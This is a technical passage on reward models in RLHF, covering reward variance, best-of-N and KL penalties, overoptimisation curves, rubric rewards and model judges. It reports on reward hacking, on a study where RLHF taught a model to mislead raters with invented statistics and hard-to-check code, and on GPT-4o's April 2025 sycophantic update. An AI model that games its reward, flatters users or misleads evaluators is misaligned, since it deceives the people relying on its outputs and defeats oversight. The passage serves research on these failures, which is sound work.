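Suppose that a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D, and that the true order of quality is A, B, C, D:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
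|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.01 | −0.9 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| D | Almost never | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Reward model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while reward model 2 reverses B and C. But model 1 gives almost the same score to everything the policy writes. The scores from model 2 have about 9,000 times the variance, so training on model 2 would quickly teach the policy to write A.

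Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3). In the example, this minimum is about 20 times longer for model 1. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives a high enough score to one good output. The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Scaling up all the scores would also raise the variance, so they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

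They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the truth, so no people judged the results. The researchers trained five reward models on its choices, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
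|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM did. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, but this result comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

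The last column of the table shows how the reward models score on other models' responses, which is what an ordinary benchmark would measure. The reward model with no training pairs from the policy scores 76.2% there, against 63.0% for the one trained entirely on such pairs. On the policy's own outputs, the second model scores higher. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate only on other models' outputs were poor at training policies, which tended to exploit their errors. This is some of the clearest evidence for collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs, a practice that developers had mostly followed without evidence.

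High reward variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, gave the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was often wrong, so the true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking could identify the best one for every policy.

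These results fit what Malik and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, because best-of-N only requires the best output to score highest. For reinforcement learning, a developer would do better to draw outputs from the policy they intend to train, have people compare some of them, and check both how often the reward model agrees with those people and how widely its scores vary.

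## What happens when text is optimised against the learned reward

Developers use a reward model's scores either to choose among finished outputs or to train the policy that writes them. Both methods favour high-scoring outputs, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. As optimisation gets stronger, more of the outputs are overrated, and eventually raters like the text less even though its score is still rising. Training can also produce text that misleads the raters themselves, which is harder to detect because their approval rises along with the score.

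### Choosing the best of N outputs

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs, leaves the policy unchanged. It is simple but uses a lot of compute, since the model must generate N outputs for every answer.

KL divergence measures how far selection or training has moved a policy's outputs from those of the reference policy. Let π_ref(s|p) be the probability that the reference policy produces output s in reply to prompt p, and π(s|p) the same probability after selection or training. The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(s|p) ÷ π_ref(s|p)] over outputs from the new policy. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

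For best-of-N, we can calculate the KL divergence without looking at any text. Suppose that a share u of the reference policy's outputs score lower than s. If s is one of N draws, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be s, so selection multiplies the probability of s by N × u^(N−1). The logarithm of this is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u over winning outputs is −1/N. If no two outputs tie, then

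KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Multiplying the number of outputs by eight adds only about 2, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference policy even when N is large.

### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so most of the cost comes during training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way. They gave each output the reward

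r_θ(s; p) − β ln[π(s|p) ÷ π_ref(s|p)]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty, which is positive when the trained policy is more likely than the reference policy to write s. The penalty's average over the trained policy's outputs is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so β determines how much the average score must rise to offset a given increase in divergence.

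The penalty discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

We can work out which policy earns the highest average reward under this penalty. Since r_θ equals β ln exp(r_θ/β), we can combine the two terms:

average reward = −β × average of ln[π(s|p) ÷ (π_ref(s|p) · exp(r_θ(s; p)/β))]

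The expression in the inner brackets would be a policy if its values for all possible outputs added up to 1. Let Z(p) be their actual total. Dividing by it gives

π*(s|p) = π_ref(s|p) · exp(r_θ(s; p)/β) ÷ Z(p)

The average reward is then β ln Z(p) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training can't change Z(p). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π*.

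A small β makes this policy very sensitive to the score. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their final models. At the optimum, scoring 0.1 higher than another output multiplies an output's relative probability by 7.4, and scoring 1 higher multiplies it by almost 500 million. Training only approximates the optimum, but a smaller β still lets the policy drift much further. In three runs against the same reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0.

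The final 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a KL divergence of 18, which best-of-N would need about 180 million outputs per prompt to match. At the same average score, raters judged summaries from reinforcement learning and best-of-N to be about equally good, even though the trained policy had moved further from its starting point, so a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean better summaries.

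### Why the highest scores contain the most error

Suppose that the quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the score equals quality plus an independent error, which has a normal distribution with the same spread. If an output scores 2 above average, we would expect half of that lead to come from quality and half from a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

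expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) ÷ [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

In this example, only half the gain in score is a real gain in quality. Under the formula, that fraction is constant, so quality keeps rising with the score, however strong the selection.

A fall requires a different kind of error. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is nonsense with a quality of −3, but the reward model gives it a score of 10. The table shows the average result of best-of-N with and without these outputs:

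| N | KL | Score, ordinary errors | Quality, ordinary errors | Score, with rare nonsense | Quality, with rare nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

Suppose one output in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above every other output. If we draw eight outputs and keep the one with the highest score, nonsense hardly ever appears. With 1,000 draws, it appears 63% of the time, and the reward model always picks it when it does. The average score is then higher than with eight draws, but the average quality is lower than that of an output chosen at random. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because only about one random pair in 500 contains a nonsense output.

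Errors can also be systematic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers are always better. It may learn that longer is better without limit, and its scores become inaccurate once the policy writes longer answers than any in the training data. Reinforcement learning readily finds such errors, because a policy that gets a high reward for one overlong answer becomes more likely to write another.

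### What raters thought of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. They trained policies with different values of β and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. With light optimisation, raters preferred the policies' summaries more often, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, raters preferred them less often while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' choices.

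The researchers published summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. One post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy wrote that he "stubbornly postponees" taking it up, then added a string of question marks, garbled remarks about his fitness and a profane plea for help. It used nearly the same words to describe a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts but were badly written.

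These failures are easy to see, so a developer can compare several versions of a policy and keep the one that raters like best, but this requires many comparisons. If raters prefer one version's summaries to the human-written ones 65% of the time and another's 62% of the time, distinguishing the two versions with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 comparisons for each. Mapping the whole curve for many reward models would take far more.

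### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a gold reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This was the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

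The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. A larger a makes the curve rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a stays the same, halving b doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

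The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, since they couldn't have adjusted the formula to the new results. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right when d is very small, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

We can see where the square root comes from by applying the best policy π* to a normal distribution of scores with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(r_θ/β) raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

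gain in score = σ√(2 × KL)

The first part of each curve, d × a, has this form. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slopes of the proxy and gold scores to random error. They attribute most of the later fall in the gold score to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

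A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only two sizes, and they warn that a more capable model might manipulate its reward in ways these curves wouldn't predict.

#### Whether a penalty prevents the fall

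The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments. When they varied it, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty affected that score only by making the policy stop drifting sooner, as ending training early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

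According to the paper, this result may depend on the training settings. A KL penalty can still be useful for stopping a run before it produces nonsense, but someone has to choose its size. No single KL limit will suit every method, since reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. A policy's KL divergence can also grow without affecting quality, or stay small while its behaviour changes greatly.

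Methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length, a known bias, changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

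### How much improvement the comparisons can support

The curves don't show how much a developer should let the policy drift for a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this with a simplified model. Every possible output has an independent quality from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction f of all outputs are suitable answers to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the outputs' quality, and a divergence budget K, which is the largest KL divergence the policy may have. They proved that

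average gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)})

The proof sets two separate limits:

- **Drift:** a policy that moves by at most K from a starting point chosen without knowledge of quality can gain at most σ√(2K).
- **Information:** M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2fM suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other output, so the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of these. The best of m outputs from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln m) above average.

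Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can get close to this limit by taking about √(2M) outputs and comparing every pair. The gain therefore grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). This still holds when raters make random Bradley–Terry errors, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

Extra comparisons help less and less under this law. Collecting ten times as many raises ln M by 2.3, which justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If we ignore the constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by about 12%, and doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

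The theorem limits the gain in quality but doesn't imply that quality will fall. Its near-optimal method scores each output by its expected quality given the comparisons, so a higher average score always means higher average quality. A real reward model falls short of this ideal, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly the model's errors accumulate once K exceeds ln M.

#### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score at any value of N. They also tried reweighting the answers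 with the formula for π* instead of selecting one.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in these peak scores that each formula explained, for best-of-N with the smallest proxy:

| The gain grows with | Labels without errors | Labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between ln M and √(ln M), because the two curves are almost the same over this range. With error-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies, with an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The general pattern stayed the same when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

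These are best-case gains, because the researchers used the gold score to find the best N. A developer doesn't have that score and would have to use human evaluations instead. The experiment also used no human raters and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

The most important limitation of this experiment, and of the one by Gao and colleagues, is that a gold model stands in for human judgement. Its labels can contain random noise, but by definition they measure the intended quality. Gao and colleagues say that their curves therefore leave out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between raters' labels and what people want. Their gold model and proxies also came from the same family of language models. Such reward models often make similar errors, so a proxy may agree with the gold model where a person would disagree with both.

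### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. In the earlier example with equal spreads of quality and error, averaging four models with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25. The share of the apparent gain that is real rises from 50% to 80%, and the true gain from best-of-64 rises from 1.7 to 2.1.

But reward models trained on the same comparisons are unlikely to have independent errors. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging four models raises the real share only to 62%, and no number of models can raise it above 67%. All the models may also learn the same bias from the raters, which averaging would not remove.

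A developer can use the ensemble more cautiously by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the scores differ widely. This would reject a nonsense output that only one model rated highly. Aouad and colleagues note earlier findings that ensembles and other cautious adjustments can reduce over-optimisation. In experiments with gold models, they helped even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles are a sensible defence against random mistakes by individual models, but not against mistakes the models share.

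Fresh comparisons can correct some shared mistakes, because people see the outputs that the current reward model is overrating. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a developer retrains the reward model in k rounds, and that the policy moves an equal distance d/k in each. If a and b stay the same, adding up the gains from the rounds gives

total gain in gold score = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

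Compared with a single round, this adds b·d·ln k. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen, so the first few rounds are the most valuable. The calculation assumes that distances add up, and it must fail for very large k, because each round becomes too short for the curve to apply. Fresh comparisons don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random error.

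By their published counts, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,700 comparisons to the data behind their earlier reward model before training their final models. Roughly two thirds of these included a summary from a policy trained against the earlier model, so raters could penalise habits the policy had learned from it.

If raters make the same mistake each time they judge the current outputs, every new round of comparisons trains the reward model to repeat it.

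### When the rater is fooled too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make people approve of wrong outputs. They used two tasks with known answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

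For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other from general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programming, they used no reward model and instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

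People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after training. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
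| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved on either task, so it accounts for almost none of the increase in approval. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, people chose wrongly between the two answers more than half the time.

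The trained model argued for wrong answers more coherently than the untrained model and made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a false claim about academic publishing with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it usually failed the first test evaluators tried.

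Evaluators used all three minutes on questions for both the original and the trained model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, since most evaluators became less accurate. When the researchers trained the model on actual correctness instead, its answers improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

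The study doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training may have favoured fluent and consistent arguments, which are more convincing whether or not they are true. The effect on a rater is the same with or without intent, but the difference matters for detection. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

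Tight time limits probably made the effect larger, and both models had only 7 billion parameters. The evaluators also judged outputs only as right or wrong, and more detailed feedback might have exposed more errors. The programming result doesn't directly test a learned reward. But ordinary raters often have only a minute or two for each comparison, and most open-ended text has no answer key to reveal their mistakes.

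Stopping training when human approval peaks wouldn't have helped here, because approval was still higher for the more misleading model. A developer would need stronger evaluations than the judgements used in training. For some outputs, experts with more time or people with better tools can provide them. Wen and colleagues suggest having language models write critiques or test cases to help evaluators, but say that researchers had rarely tested such help on misleading errors.

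### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which by its own count had 500 million weekly users. It released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within about a week of the release, OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened.

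In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and paying too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gives more detail about the training. The new reward from users' ratings was one of several changes, along with better use of memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

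This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from the ratings. But they are a plausible cause because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared the responses of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but they were more concerned about its tone and had not specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

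The A/B test before release used human evaluation, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward. If people rate flattery highly, training on those ratings will encourage it, and a flattering model will then score well in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

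OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and offer some users early access so they could give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was experts' impressions and the A/B results were good. This last change is probably the most useful against errors that users share, because it lets a developer act on a problem that both the reward and the ratings have missed. But it works only if the experts notice the problem and the company is willing to disappoint users who like the new model.

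## Rubrics, model judges and other ways to define the reward

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, but neither the reward nor the release tests measured what bothered them. One remedy is to write down the qualities that matter and score each one. Developers can also have a language model judge outputs and explain its verdicts, compare outputs with a reference answer, or train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

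| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A prompt, an output and a list of criteria | The weighted share of criteria that the output meets | The criteria, or reference answers from which a model writes them |
| Model judge | A prompt, one or more outputs, and instructions | A written verdict or a score | The instructions, and labels for training or checking the judge |
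| Reference-based scorer | An output and a reference answer | A score from 0 to 1 | Reference answers and example ratings |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | A trained policy, whose probabilities imply a score | The comparisons |

### Scoring a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. A model judge, meaning a language model that assesses outputs, decides whether the output meets each criterion. Let w_j be the weight of criterion j, and let c_j be 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The reward is then

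R(s; p) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps each prompt's reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the prompt has. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can check.

One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts) for a full correction. The reference answer is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

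Consider two invented answers. Answer A works through the whole calculation and warns about overcorrection, but recommends 500 mEq. Answer B only says to give about 150 mEq, because a quick full correction would be dangerous. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the rubric scores them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
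| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood result as severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **4.3/5.3 = 0.81** | **2.6/5.3 = 0.49** |

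Answer A recommends more than three times the right dose but gets a much higher reward, because six smaller successes outweigh one serious error. The reward is wrong even though the judge made no mistakes, because the formula lets an output make up for missing one criterion by meeting others.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall in their experiments, though it is harder to see how the judge weighs the criteria. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, and compared each with a model trained on a judge's scores without a rubric. Rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

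The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning to score well with that particular grader. The science test has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

#### Where the criteria come from

Physicians are too expensive to write criteria for 20,000 questions, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write between 7 and 20 for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, they compared several sources of reward:

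| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria the model wrote with a reference answer were about as useful as the physicians'. Criteria it wrote without one were barely better than comparing outputs with the reference directly, but they still raised the score about 8 points above the unaided judge's result. Adding a reference answer raised it by only about 4 more.

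Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at writing such criteria, because doing so requires predicting another model's mistakes. Later work found that the lack of good criteria of this kind can do serious damage.

### Outputs that satisfy the list without being good

A bad output can get a high rubric score if the judge credits criteria that the output doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions.

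#### Errors by the judge

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 76% of science criteria, wrongly credited 20% and wrongly rejected 4%. Wrongly crediting a criterion is dangerous in training because it rewards the policy for whatever caused the error.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what share of that new credit, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

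| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, the policy seemed to be learning mostly how to get undeserved credit from the weaker judge. Often the judge gave credit when an output met only one part of a two-part criterion. In other cases, it inferred a claim that the output never made, or accepted an output that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error, but about one-seventh as often. After step 200, the policy trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

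Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference should shrink as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, although the judge's own scores kept rising. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal what the rubric had left out.

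#### Gaps in the rubric

Even with the stronger judge, the rubrics rewarded worse medical answers. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points better for completeness, but 0.85 worse for factual correctness and 2.91 worse for conciseness.

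The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational and comes from only one trained policy per condition, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that model-written warnings about mistakes had no effect.

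*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that the weighted sum is also part of the problem. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

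The researchers then edited answers from the untrained model to find out what the reward was paying for. They compared the usual weighted sum with ProRubric, their own method:

| Edit to the answer | Change in weighted sum | Change in ProRubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

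Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point. With the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice therefore lowered the reward no more than a paraphrase could, while adding a medical term raised it substantially.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that removes the credit if the answer makes a serious error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains. In the bicarbonate example, one group could hold the three criteria about the dose and its risks, and another the four about the calculation. Answer A, with the wrong dose, would then get 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, and answer B would get 0.49. This removes most of A's advantage but doesn't put the safer answer first, because credit for the calculation can still make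 up for a dangerous dose.

With ProRubric, the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, against 26.0 with the weighted sum, and did better on the criteria for each conversation. But it remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered only about a third of the drop, so the weighted sum can't explain all of it. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset avoided the drop entirely, which suggests trying good examples before reinforcement learning on a rubric.

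The harm also occurred only for some kinds of request. In writing and dialogue, two model judges preferred the answers of the policy trained with the weighted sum. Extra material is probably less dangerous in a story than in medical advice.

Other groups try to repair the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the policy isn't always optimised against the same list. This last method helps mainly with a policy that has learned to exploit the judge, because it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

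Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem ignores the reasoning, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number gets full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises such arguments. It also reports that combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

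### Judges that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict or score, whereas an ordinary reward model produces only a number. DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2025, writes principles suited to the request and then critiques the outputs against them. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the model to choose good principles and apply them accurately. It also designed the model to judge outputs better when given more computation.

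A model that writes its own principles can handle requests that nobody has written a rubric for. But a person then has to check the principles as well as the verdict, because a sound critique based on the wrong principle still gives the wrong reward.

#### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label records which output a rater preferred, but not why. In the flea-control example, one rater might pick summary A because it keeps the worry about the dogs, and another because it reads more smoothly. Both choices produce the same label, so a reward model can learn whichever quality is easier to detect.

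Training a judge to write its reasons doesn't solve this if the reward depends only on the verdict. A judge that guesses between two outputs is right half the time, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever reasons it wrote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human reviewer preferred answer A because B contained historical errors. The judge also chose A, so it would have earned full reward, even though it missed those errors and wrote that both answers were factually correct and A was better organised.

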